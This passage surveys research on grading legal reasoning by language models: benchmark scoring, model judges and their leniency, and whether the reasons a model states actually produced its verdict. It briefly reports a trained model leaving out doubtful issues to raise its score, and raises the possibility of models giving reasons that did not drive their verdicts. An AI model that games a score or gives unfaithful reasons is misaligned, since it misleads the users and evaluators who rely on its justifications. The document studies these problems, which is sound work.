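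In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy sue for payment after the insured person's death. The issues are nested roughly like this:

- Must the insurer pay?
  - Was the death an insured accident?
    - Was it sudden?
    - Was it fortuitous?
    - Was it external, for example because the person choked, or did an existing medical condition cause it?

The model under test has to predict the court's order and explain its prediction. A model judge then checks, for each issue, whether the answer addresses it and reaches the court's conclusion. The score is out of 10:

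score = 5F + 2(c ÷ N) + 3(k ÷ N)

F is 1 if the predicted order is right and 0 if it is wrong. N is the number of issues below the top of the tree, c is the number of those the answer covers, and k is the number it covers and decides correctly.

Suppose a case has four issues. An answer predicts the right order, covers two of the issues and decides one of them correctly. It scores 5 + 2(2 ÷ 4) + 3(1 ÷ 4), or 6.75.

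An answer with the right order and no reasons would score 5, the same as an answer that decided all four issues as the court did but got the order wrong. Evaluators therefore need to look at the three parts separately to tell a lucky guess from a slip at the last step.

The parts can also distinguish between two wrong verdicts. In one case, a company in debt had paid off one creditor at the expense of the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash and EXAONE 3.5 32B, a Korean model, both predicted the wrong order. Gemini identified all three conditions for treating the payment as a fraud on the other creditors, while EXAONE identified only one.

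Using judgments as the standard has drawbacks. The tree contains the arguments the parties made, so a model gets no credit for a good argument their lawyers overlooked. The facts also come from a text the court wrote after reaching its decision, as in early work on predicting decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. Lee and colleagues drew facts from the whole judgment because the section headed "Facts" often omits details relevant to the evidence. This makes the cases answerable, but also means someone has already picked out most of the important facts.

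Mistakes by the model that built the trees seem to be a smaller problem. Lee and colleagues corrected the 300 test cases by hand. They also inspected 50 of the uncorrected training cases and found one unanswerable and three only partly answerable.

### How far graders agree on the issues

Two groups of Korean lawyers, seven people in all, independently graded models' answers to 44 of the test cases. Their scores agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87 (on the same scale as kappa). Model judges from OpenAI and Google reached between 0.62 and 0.74 against the lawyers, so not all met the usual minimum of 0.67. Small open models did worse, and the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 tested reached only 0.20.

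These figures may reflect agreement about the verdicts more than agreement about the reasons. Lee and colleagues calculated alpha from the squared differences between total scores. In a case with seven issues, two graders who disagree only about the final order differ by 5 points. If they disagree only about one issue, with one grader thinking the answer covers it and decides it correctly and the other thinking the answer doesn't cover it, they differ by 5 ÷ 7 of a point. After squaring, the disagreement about the order counts 49 times as much. Graders can usually tell easily whether an answer predicted the right order, so they could have a high alpha and still disagree fairly often about the reasons. An alpha for the issues alone would be more informative.

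On individual issues, Gemini 2.0 Flash was too lenient. It often gave credit where the lawyers did not, and rarely withheld credit they had given. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the judge accepting legal concepts that were similar to the right ones but not the same. They used this judge for their main results, so the published scores are probably somewhat too high. Even so, the best of the 12 models, GPT-4.1, scored only 5.71.

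The model judges agreed with one another more when they graded one issue at a time than when they had the full judgment to refer to and gave the whole answer a single mark from 0 to 10.

### From sub-issues to verdicts

Lee and colleagues used the trees to check whether mistakes on narrow issues go with mistakes on the broader issues above them. A model was much less likely to decide an issue correctly if it had missed all the sub-issues or got some of them wrong. In the insurance case, OpenAI's o3 relied on a paramedic's report to conclude that the person had choked, and so wrongly treated the death as external. A smaller EXAONE model never listed the three conditions for an insured accident, and its analysis went wrong from that point.

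This pattern suggests that bad reasons lead to bad verdicts, but it could also arise without one mistake causing the next, because weak models make more mistakes at every level of the tree, as do all models on hard cases. A direct test would be to give a model the court's findings on the sub-issues and measure how much its verdicts improve.

Some further evidence comes from an experiment in which Lee and colleagues trained two versions of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, one on the full LEGIT score and the other only on whether the order was right. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

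| Model | LEGIT score |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B before training | 4.02 |
| Gemma 3 4B trained on the order alone | 4.31 |
| Gemma 3 4B trained on the full score | 4.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B, a larger model, without this training | 4.82 |

As expected, training on the full score raised that score. The version trained this way also predicted more orders correctly than the version trained only to predict orders. If this result holds up, developers who care only about verdicts would still gain by grading the reasons. But Lee and colleagues ran each kind of training only once and tested the results on 300 cases, so the difference may be partly luck.

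Training on the full score made the model more accurate on both orders and issues, but it covered fewer issues than before, even though the formula never deducts points for addressing an issue. Lee and colleagues explain that getting a sub-issue wrong puts the conclusions that depend on it at greater risk than leaving it out does. In a case with seven issues, a model that leaves out an issue it would have got wrong loses 2 ÷ 7, or about 0.29 points. The order is worth 5 points, so the omission raises the model's expected score if it makes the right order at least 6 percentage points more likely.

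A model trained this way may therefore leave out doubtful issues, which are often the ones a client most needs to hear about. Its verdicts would improve, but its justifications would become less complete.

Lee and colleagues used a keyword search to give the models ten passages of relevant law for each case. This raised scores by about 0.4 points and improved all three parts of the score, even though the search found only about 4% of the authorities the court cited. The researchers suspect that reading any legal text prompts a model to reason more like a lawyer.

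LEGIT does not check which authorities an answer cites. Lee and colleagues left this out because several decisions often support the same rule. They found at least 25 Supreme Court cases associated with one point about fraudulent payments, while each judgment cited only one or two. An answer could therefore score well on LEGIT and still count as a hallucination under Magesh and colleagues' labels.

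### Five checks for complete grounds

Zhao and colleagues, whose benchmark supplied the example of the rejected insurance claim, set a stricter standard. They give a model the rules and the facts and ask for a decision. The cases concern government policies, contracts, administrative rules and basketball trades under the league's collective agreement. For each case, they specify which findings the model must make, what support each finding needs and how the findings combine.

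A justification gives complete grounds if it passes five checks:

1. **Rule use:** each finding relies on the rules that govern it.
2. **Condition:** every required finding is present and agrees with the reference solution.
3. **Evidence:** the case material supports each finding.
4. **Aggregation:** the reasoning combines all the required findings in the way the rules prescribe.
5. **Outcome:** the verdict is right.

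Some cases have more than one acceptable reference solution, and the justification must pass all five checks against the same one. Let W be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and let C be 1 if the grading software could process the answer. Then:

correct-answer gap = P(W = 0 | the verdict is right and C = 1)

Zhao and colleagues divide the grading between a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a fixed program. The model reads the reasoning trace and lists the findings, rules and evidence it states. The model sees neither the reference solution nor the separately reported verdict, so it cannot use them to fill in a missing step. The program then compares the list with the reference solution. In LEGIT, by contrast, the judge can see the court's conclusion while reading the answer, which may be one reason for its leniency.

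The list is the weak point because GPT-5.6 Sol may miss something that the trace states. The program would then wrongly record an omission, and the gap would look larger than it is.

Three senior legal professionals checked the automatic labels on 720 answers, and their majority view matched the label on 87% of them. This figure includes 144 wrong verdicts, on which agreement is guaranteed because a wrong verdict fails the outcome check. On the right verdicts, the majority view matched the label for 483 out of 576, or 84%. The errors went in both directions, and replacing the automatic labels with the human ones changed the gap by less than 2 points in each of the four kinds of case.

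The professionals worked from the same reference solutions as the program, so their review supports the labelling but does not show that the standard itself is sensible.

### How large the gap is

Zhao and colleagues tested six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and collected 16 answers to each prompt.

| Model | Right verdicts | Right verdicts with complete grounds (share of all answers) | Correct-answer gap | Gap without the aggregation check |
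|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.9% | 10.7% | 76.7% | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 49.1% | 26.1% | 48.8% | 46.6% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 74.4% | 47.9% | 36.7% | 32.2% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 77.7% | 56.3% | 28.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.8% | 63.5% | 25.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 87.7% | 66.6% | 24.8% | 17.5% |
| **Mean** | **69.4%** | **45.2%** | **40.2%** | **35.7%** |

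Models with more right verdicts had smaller gaps, but the gap did not vanish as accuracy rose. The larger Qwen model's accuracy was about 4 points higher than the smaller one's, but their gaps were almost the same.

One answer with the right verdict but a faulty justification concerns a benefit for people who were treated for a disability and would probably have been discharged from the army because of it. The case file says only that the applicant's father served in the army and lost a leg. The model wrote "He lost a leg, likely discharged", but the file does not establish that discharge was likely. The verdict, that there was not enough evidence, was still right because the file does not mention any treatment either.

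Zhao and colleagues also varied how much the models had to read. Adding a few misleading passages made little difference. When the models worked from longer extracts of real contracts and rule books, the share of answers with complete grounds fell by an average of 6.7 points. A gap measured on neatly selected passages therefore probably understates the problem in ordinary files.

### When a short argument is enough

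The most serious objection to these figures is that a valid argument can count as incomplete. Zhao and colleagues accept this and give an example. A model had to compare three statements with a contract and answer "negative" if the contract contradicted any of them. It correctly found that the contract supported the first statement, left the second undecided and contradicted the third. It then answered "negative" because of the third statement, which is all the rule requires. The model failed the aggregation check because its conclusion did not mention the other two findings.

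This reasoning is sound, so the gap does not measure how often the models reasoned wrongly, and it would be a mistake to report that 40% of their right verdicts were lucky.

Leaving out the aggregation check reduces the average gap only from 40.2% to 35.7%, but this does not fully answer the objection, because a model that looked only at the third statement would still fail the condition check.

Of the 4,187 right verdicts with incomplete grounds, only 391 left out a required finding, while 1,237 included a finding that disagreed with the reference solution. These wrong findings account for about 30% of the incomplete answers, or roughly a tenth of all right verdicts. This is a better estimate of how often a right verdict came with a plain mistake than the total number of incomplete answers, though it leaves out findings that were correct but unsupported.

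Rule use was the most common failure, affecting about 44% of the incomplete answers. Nearly a third of the incomplete answers failed only that check. A model can fail it by making the right finding without invoking the rule behind it.

Brevity alone does not seem to explain the gap, which shrank only slightly when Zhao and colleagues asked the models for every condition, rule, piece of evidence and step. The average gap was 40.1% with the original prompt, 38.1% with a new prompt that asked for free prose and 38.8% with one that set headings. But the benchmark grades reasoning traces, and instructions may have less influence on those than on an answer written for a reader. The result therefore does not show that a model asked to draft a decision letter would leave out as much.

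### A similar figure that measures something else

Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, reports that 50% to 69% of small models' (7 to 8 billion parameters) right answers rested on flawed reasoning. The questions covered school mathematics, science and facts from several articles. As an illustration, a model asked for 15% of 80 multiplies 80 by 0.2, which is 16, but still gives the right answer, 12.

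Three model judges gave each step of the reasoning 1 if it was right, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. Advani classed the reasoning as flawed if the average was below 0.8, and the headline figure depends on that threshold. A two-step answer with one partly flawed step averages 0.75 and fails, while a five-step answer with one completely wrong step averages exactly 0.8 and passes.

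Advani's method also differs from the one in RGDT-Bench in that it detects errors but not omissions, because it scores only the steps the model wrote. The two sets of percentages are therefore not directly comparable, even though they overlap.

Prompts that told the models to criticise their reasoning or verify each step did not help here either. They lowered the reasoning scores in 78% of the conditions tested, usually by a small amount.

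### Spotting incomplete grounds without a reference solution

Someone who uses an AI system to decide a new case has no reference solution. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested whether existing graders could recognise incomplete grounds from only the prompt, the reasoning trace and the verdict. They tried fifteen model judges, given a rubric describing the five checks, and three reward models, which are trained to score answers numerically.

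The performance measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a grader scores a randomly chosen complete answer higher than a randomly chosen incomplete one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two complete answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two incomplete ones score 0.7 and 0.5. The complete answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. A grader that guesses at random would average 50%.

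When the test included wrong verdicts, the best grader reached 70.5%. But wrong verdicts always count as incomplete, so a grader can do well by spotting them. On right verdicts alone, the best of the eighteen graders reached only 57.3%, and several were within 2 points of chance. Three judges assessed the answer about the soldier who lost a leg, and they put the probability that its grounds were complete at 90%, 90% and 98%.

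GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the judges, scored 54.6%, although the same model extracts the claims for the automatic labels, which matched the lawyers' view fairly well. As a judge, it has to work out what a trace should have stated, whereas for the labels it only has to list what the trace states, and a program checks those claims against a reference solution. The poor results therefore do not show that model judges are useless when they have a good reference solution.

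Zhao and colleagues then trained reward models on their own labels, starting from Qwen3.5-9B. They trained one to predict whether the grounds were complete, and another, using the same prompts, traces and verdicts, to predict whether the verdict was right. The table compares these reward models with four of the model judges, using only answers with right verdicts.

| Grader | AUROC | Incomplete answers it caught | Complete answers it passed |
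|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50.9% | 31.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.6% | 14.9% | 91.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 56.0% | 9.0% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 57.3% | 20.8% | 86.2% |
| Reward model trained on verdicts | 58.9% | 20.7% | 87.0% |
| Reward model trained on complete grounds | 69.2% | 33.6% | 84.2% |

The reward model trained on complete grounds had an advantage over the judges because it had learned from thousands of answers to the same kinds of case. Comparing it with the other reward model is fairer, since the two differ only in what they learned to predict. The 10.4-point difference between them shows that labels for the grounds contain information missing from labels for the verdict. Even so, the better reward model missed two thirds of the incomplete answers.

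A score like this could also help choose between answers. Zhao and colleagues used each reward model to pick the highest-scoring of the 16 answers a model had written to each prompt.

| How the answer was chosen | Complete grounds | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 51.0% | 72.6% |
| Reward model trained on verdicts | 59.5% | 82.0% |
| Reward model trained on complete grounds | 60.7% | 82.5% |
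| Best possible choice | 76.4% | 89.6% |

Both reward models did much better than random choice, but training on complete grounds raised the share of answers with complete grounds by only 1.2 points. The 95% confidence interval for this gain runs from −0.2 to 2.6 points, so there may be no real gain. The interval for the gain in right verdicts also includes zero.

The advantage probably shrinks because both reward models already avoid many answers with wrong verdicts, which are always incomplete. Nearly a quarter of the sets also had no answer with complete grounds among the 16, so no selection method could have found one.

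## How reliable language models are as graders of reasoning

Zhao and colleagues found that model judges without a reference solution could barely tell complete grounds from incomplete ones when the verdict was right. Most evaluators give their judges more help, and on law exams such judges can agree with human graders about as well as the humans agree with one another. But researchers usually measure this agreement on total marks, and a judge can closely match human totals while missing bad reasons behind right verdicts.

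### What a model judge receives and returns

A language model acting as a judge usually receives the task, a rubric, a reference solution and the answer to be graded. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, prints its grading instructions in full. Its main judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, grades solutions to exam cases like those set for German law students. It returns a mark and a paragraph of reasons for each of ten dimensions.

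| Dimension | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct result | 20 |
| Knowledge of definitions, statutes and legal disputes | 15 |
| Subsumption and quality of argument | 15 |
| Finding all the important issues | 10 |
| Right legal basis, examined in a sensible order | 10 |
| Most attention to the hardest points | 10 |
| Hypothesis, definition, subsumption and result in that order | 10 |
| Organisation | 5 |
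| Language and terminology | 3 |
| Citations and care with the facts | 2 |

The judge adds up the points and converts the total to German grade points, with 50 out of 100 needed to pass. Like German examiners, it must give comparable credit to a defensible solution that departs from the reference, must not punish one mistake twice, and must give nothing for legal buzzwords that the writer neither defines nor applies. Since the result counts for only 20 points, a well-argued answer with the wrong result can still pass.

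### Correlation, kappa and the replacement test

Correlation shows whether two graders' marks rise and fall together. It is 1 if they do so in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship. A model that scores every answer 20 points higher than a human grader does still has a correlation of 1 with that grader, even though it passes answers that the human would fail.

Kappa measures how often graders make the same decision, after allowing for chance:

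kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a human each pass half the answers. They would agree on 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. For marks on a scale, researchers often use a weighted version that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four grade points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

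Neither measure shows whether a judge could take a human grader's place. Nagl and colleagues therefore use a replacement test that Calderon and colleagues published in 2025. Suppose three reviewers give an answer 50, 60 and 70 points and the judge gives it 58. To test the judge against the reviewer who gave 50, the evaluator checks which of the two came closer to the other reviewers' marks. The judge's 58 is closer to 60 and 70, so the judge wins on this answer.

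The evaluator repeats this for every answer the reviewer marked. The judge can replace that reviewer if the evidence shows that the reviewer's lead, if any, is smaller than a set margin, which accounts for the judge's lower cost. The judge passes the test if it can replace at least half of the reviewers.

### How the judges did on German exam cases

Nagl and colleagues checked their judges on 45 solutions to 15 cases. Each case had one solution by a person working without AI, one by a person who could use it, and one by a model. Three reviewers marked each solution without knowing its source.

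On the 30 human-written solutions, GPT-5.4 mini's marks correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average, and its pass-or-fail decisions had a kappa of 0.60. On the 15 model-written solutions, the correlation was 0.64 and the kappa was 0.40. Its average mark was almost identical to the reviewers', but its mark on a typical human-written solution differed from theirs by 10.8 points out of 100. That is about 2.7 grade points on the German scale, enough to turn a pass into a fail.

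Matching the reviewers was not a very demanding standard. The highest and lowest of the three marks for a solution were on average 23.9 points apart, or 5.2 grade points. Nagl and colleagues compare this with the 6.47 grade points in Hufeld's experiment, but his range covers 15 or 16 graders per paper. Three graders who varied as much as his would typically be only about 3.1 grade points apart. The reviewers in BenGER therefore seem to have disagreed more than Hufeld's graders, which makes it easier for a judge to agree with the other reviewers as closely as any one reviewer does.

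The table shows the replacement test for six judges, along with how far each judge's average mark was above or below the reviewers'.

| Judge | Reviewers it could replace, human-written solutions | Reviewers it could replace, model-written solutions | Difference in marks, human-written | Difference in marks, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | −2.1 | +1.4 |
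| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +0.6 | +6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +6.8 | +18.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +2.1 | +5.8 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +8.7 | +16.7 |

Two judges passed the test when grading human-written solutions, and none passed when grading model-written ones. Nagl and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to establish the two passes. Each reviewer marked between 7 and 21 of the human-written or model-written solutions, while the test's creators recommend 50 to 100. Every judge's confidence interval includes a failing result.

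The same warning applies to the failures. GPT-5.4 mini came closer than one reviewer on six of nine model-written solutions, but this did not count as a win. However, its lower correlation suggests that it grades models' solutions less well than people's, which is a problem because evaluators mostly want judges for grading models.

Language model judges seem more reliable for ranking systems than for deciding whether an answer is good enough. All six judges ranked the benchmark's 12 systems in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 between the main judge and the others. But when they graded the same solutions, the share they passed ranged from 58% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 88% for Qwen3.5.

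### What a rubric and a sample solution add

The highest published correlation between a language model's marks and human graders' marks is 0.93, on American law school exams. In *Grading Machines*, Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026) gave a model a detailed rubric and had it regrade exams in civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations that professors had already marked. *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.80 without explicit guidance. Both figures are best results rather than averages.

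The improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the model graded better. Eric Posner, one of the professors behind the study, says that an exam has no objective grade, only "a distribution of reasonable grades". He explains in the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* that a tighter rubric brings the model closer to one professor's approach. It can also constrain judgment when a student gives a good answer that the professor did not expect.

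Al Zubaer and colleagues tested 27 models as graders on two German law cases, varying how much help each model received. The table gives the weighted kappa between the human grades and those of GPT-5, the best grader.

| What the judge received | Public law (16 solutions) | Criminal law (71 solutions) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal instructions | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Detailed instructions and a sample solution | 0.79 | 0.39 |
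| Detailed instructions and a rubric | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Detailed instructions, a rubric and a sample solution | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The rubric helped GPT-5 more than the sample solution did, and the two together helped most. This was the general pattern, but GPT-5.1 got worse with more guidance. In public law, its agreement fell from 0.60 with minimal instructions to 0.36 with full guidance. An evaluator can't assume that a newer model will judge better, or that more guidance will help it.

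Al Zubaer and colleagues suspect that the criminal law task was harder to grade. The criminal law students had several months and could use any research materials, and their solutions averaged 6,573 words. The public law students had five hours and only the statutes, and their solutions averaged 1,481 words.

The grading also differed. The instructor who set the public law exam graded it with his own rubric. Research assistants graded the criminal law solutions, and another legal expert later wrote the rubric, which may not weight the issues as the instructor intended. With only one case from each field, the results do not show that criminal law is generally harder for models to grade.

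The kappa of 0.91 for public law matches the agreement between human graders of that exam. There is no figure for agreement between human graders in criminal law, so the kappa of 0.60 there might be poor or might be close to what people would achieve. The public law result is also uncertain because it rests on 16 solutions. An ordinary correlation of 0.91 in a sample that small has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.76 to 0.97.

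### Why a high correlation can hide bad reasons

Suppose a human and a language model each grade ten answers on a 100-point scale, with a pass mark of 60. They give the same scores to eight. The other two answers reach the right verdict for a false reason, like the deadline answer in the insurance example. The human fails both, but the model doesn't detect the false reasons and passes both.

| Answers | Human's marks | Judge's marks |
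|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary answers | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | The same |
| Two right verdicts with a false reason | 50, 50 | 70, 70 |

The correlation is 0.93, the same as the best result in *Grading Machines*, although the judge missed every false reason behind a right verdict. Adding more ordinary answers on which the two agree would raise the correlation further. An evaluator has to look separately at answers with right verdicts and faulty justifications to find out whether a judge can detect the faults.

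In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 model judges mark the same 15 answers to a mock Thai bar exam. The official marking scheme grades the reasoning behind right and wrong answers on separate scales. A right answer with unusable reasoning gets 0 or 1 out of 10, less than a wrong answer with good reasoning.

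One question depended on an exception that protects people who deal with a company in good faith. Three candidates reached the right answer but cited only the general rule. The marking scheme does not specify how to mark this. One examiner penalized the omission heavily and gave 1 or 2 points, while the other two gave between 6 and 8.

Of the 26 judges, 22 gave marks in or near the range of the two lenient examiners. Three fell in between, and only one, the small GPT-5.4 Nano, gave marks close to the strict examiner's. On the two questions where the marking scheme was clear, the examiners and a panel of three leading models showed the same level of agreement (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75).

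This doesn't show that the judges were wrong, since two qualified examiners gave similar marks and the evidence comes from three answers to one question. But an evaluator who wants answers to give complete grounds would agree with the strict examiner, and hardly any of the models would mark that strictly without explicit instructions.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that benchmark makers usually choose the judge that agrees best with a human panel, which preserves the majority's view. This explains why a lenient judge would be chosen, but not why nearly all the models were lenient to begin with.

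In *GradeLegal*, the median mark of three large open models agreed with the human grade better than the best of the three did alone, at 0.88 compared with 0.79 in public law. But combining judges only cancels out errors that differ between them, so adding more judges wouldn't do much to correct a preference that they share.

### Leniency, length and loyalty to the reference solution

Uniform leniency is easy to correct, because an evaluator can have people mark a sample, measure the average difference and subtract it. Leniency can also vary with who wrote the answer. In BenGER, Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 7 points too generous to human-written solutions and 18 points too generous to model-written ones, so a correction based on the human-written solutions would leave the models' marks about 11 points too high. Judges can also be lenient about particular faults. Lee and colleagues found that their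 judge accepted legal concepts that were only similar to the right ones.

Judges may also favour long answers, though length and quality are hard to separate because a good answer often needs more words. In *MM-OPERA* (2025), a test of how models associate ideas across images and text, the correlation between length and score was 0.38 when the judge scored answers in the ordinary way and 0.29 when it scored the reasoning process. The researchers consider these correlations acceptable. A clearer test would be to pad an answer and check whether its score rises.

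As a judge in BenGER, GPT-5.4 mini did not always reward length. Of 6,959 solutions to published exam cases, it gave 992 long ones low marks for subsumption and depth. This count leaves out any padded answers that the model scored too highly, because it is based on the model's own marks.

A language model acting as a judge can change its preference depending on who it is told wrote an answer. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tested this by attributing answers to an expert, a human, a language model or an unknown source. GPT-4o favoured answers attributed to experts most, then those attributed to humans, then those attributed to language models. Nagl and colleagues avoid this problem by not telling the judge who wrote a solution. But confident phrasing may also sway a judge, and an evaluator can't remove it without rewriting the answer. It may sway human graders too, so a test of whether graders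 recognise sound reasoning has to include convincing answers with known mistakes.

A language model grading against a reference solution may treat that solution's route to the verdict as the only correct one. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that changing the reference answer or the order of the rubric could shift a model's scores. It still recommends including a reference answer that would earn full marks, because this made scoring more reliable.

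Nagl and colleagues tested whether their judge favored solutions worded like the reference solution, and found that it gave solutions sharing many words with the reference lower marks than the human reviewers did. This is weaker evidence against such a preference than it seems, because those solutions also tended to get the highest human marks, and a judge that avoided extreme marks would produce the same pattern.

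Two answers can also share wording without sharing a line of argument. Nagl and colleagues report that much of the remaining disagreement between judge and reviewers was about presentation, and about results reached by a different route from the one in the reference solution. The instruction to credit defensible alternatives had apparently not solved the problem.

Some judges write out their reasoning before giving a mark. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that this made a model more resistant to every bias tested, including preferences for longer answers and for answers in a particular position.

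### When the verdict colours the mark for reasoning

A language model judge may score reasoning too generously when the verdict is right. Some evaluators try to prevent this by instructing the judge to score the two separately, which helps only if the judge can assess the reasoning independently of the verdict. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026), for example, the judge gives 0 or 1 for the final answer and a separate mark from 0 to 5 for the quality of the reasoning.

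Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models on a task similar to grading justifications. They told each model to answer a question correctly but give a wrong explanation, and to present the explanation as if it were right. They then showed the same model its response and asked whether the response combined a correct answer with incorrect or misleading reasoning. Other versions of the test used different combinations. A model that guessed would be right half the time.

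| What the model had to write | How often it later recognised this |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer, wrong reasons | 90% |
| Right answer, right reasons | 83% |
| Right answer, wrong reasons | 79% |
| Right answer, incomplete reasons | 46% |

The models recognised wrong reasons less often when the answer was right, as one would expect if the verdict influenced them. Results ranged from 47% for GPT-5 to 100% for the older GPT-4o.

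However, nobody checked whether the reasons were wrong. If GPT-5 was asked to write a bad explanation but wrote a sound one, and later correctly judged it to be sound, the test would count that judgment as a failure. The comparison between right and wrong answers has the same weakness, because a model may more easily write bad reasons for a wrong answer than for a right one.

The result for incomplete reasons is even harder to interpret, because the example of one that Mancoridis and Hitzig gave the models is actually sufficient. The question is which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the reason is that only 11 isn't divisible by 2 or 3. They explain that one would also have to rule out 5, but no number below 25 needs that check. Some of the apparent failures may be cases where the judge correctly accepted a sufficient reason.

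When a model checks its own work, its agreement with its earlier answer is poor evidence that either the answer or the check is correct. Across all twelve tests, the models that agreed most with themselves also tended to repeat more medical mistakes from a list that doctors had validated.

Hiding the verdict may not be enough either, because a judge can often infer it from the reasons. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that a judge that can't tell whether an answer is correct is unlikely to judge the reasoning reliably, since both require the same knowledge. On that view, a judge needs to know the right verdict but should not raise the reasoning score because the verdict is correct.

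A better experiment would keep the reasons the same and change only the stated verdict. If the mark for reasoning rises when the verdict is right, the verdict is influencing it. The evaluator would need to leave out any criterion that rewards consistency between reasons and verdict, since swapping the verdict makes an answer less consistent. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) uses a similar design to test a different influence, showing judges an unchanged answer with or without a random score from an earlier review.

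### Why one benchmark finds a gap of 4% and another 40%

BenGER also includes 531 short legal questions that models answer with yes or no and a brief justification. Nagl and colleagues conclude that an answer's verdict and reasoning rarely differ in quality. Of 6,365 answers, 4,824 had the right verdict, and the judge found weak subsumption in 175 of those. The correct-answer gap is therefore about 3.6%, compared with the average of 40.2% that Zhao and colleagues found in RGDT-Bench.

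Most of the difference probably comes from the definitions. BenGER's figure counts only answers with a low mark for subsumption, whereas RGDT-Bench also counts omissions. If the RGDT-Bench count is limited to right verdicts with a wrong finding, the fault most like weak subsumption, the figures are roughly 4% and 10%.

The remaining difference could come from the models or the texts. RGDT-Bench tested only open-weight models, and in BenGER open-weight models gave right answers with weak subsumption about four times as often as the leading closed models. Zhao and colleagues also graded long reasoning traces, while the models in BenGER wrote short justifications, averaging 49 to 167 words depending on the model, which left less room for mistakes.

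Zhao and colleagues withheld the separately reported verdict from the model that read the reasoning, whereas in BenGER a single judge saw the verdict and the reference solution and marked both the result and the subsumption in one reply. For the short questions, BenGER also instructed the judge to limit the total mark greatly if the verdict was wrong. This design could make verdict and reasoning look more closely connected than they are.

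BenGER's figures give some reason to suspect this. The judge found 1,541 wrong verdicts, 222 with sound subsumption and 1,319 with weak or middling reasoning. If poor reasoning led to the right verdict half the time, there should be a similar number of right verdicts with poor reasoning, but the judge found 175 with weak subsumption.

Part of this has an innocent explanation. When a yes-or-no question depends on one condition, getting that condition wrong usually produces the wrong answer, so poor reasoning leads to the right answer less than half the time. Some of the 1,319 answers also had middling rather than weak reasoning, while the count of 175 leaves out right verdicts with middling reasoning. Lawyers could settle the matter by grading the subsumption in a sample of the right answers with the "yes" or "no" removed.

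## Whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the verdict

Even a perfect grader can assess only the stated reasons, so a justification can earn full marks when something else, such as the claimant's postcode, caused the verdict.

### The facsimile problem

Haas and colleagues address this difficulty in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They distinguish moral performance (producing morally appropriate outputs) from moral competence (producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations). According to UAB's account of the paper, models' training text already includes the standard moral test questions, along with commentary on the answers. A model can therefore reproduce a good verdict and good reasons without having worked out either. Haas and colleagues call this the "facsimile problem", according to the news report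 *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*.

Reading a justification more carefully doesn't show whether its reasons produced the verdict. In the experiments behind *A moral Turing test*, people guessed whether a human or a language model had written a justification. They were right more often than chance but less than 75% of the time, and they showed no overall preference for the human justifications. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) sorted more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas by Kohlberg's stages of moral development, and found that the models overwhelmingly used the language of the highest stages. It suggests that the models may have acquired this language as a style in training. That is plausible, though classic dilemmas are also the ones a model is most likely to have seen before.

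Haas and colleagues propose adversarial questions that are new to the model and that it will get wrong if it guesses at the expected answer. One involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. A model that judges by resemblance to familiar cases might condemn this as incest.

They also want evaluators to vary the details of each question. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if the lie protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should change its verdict when the party is added but not when Monday is changed to Tuesday.

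Such tests show which considerations affect a model's verdicts, but a model could respond to the right considerations and write down others, as Huckleberry Finn does. To test faithfulness, an evaluator has to compare the considerations that affect the verdict with the reasons the model gives.

### When the reasons support a different answer

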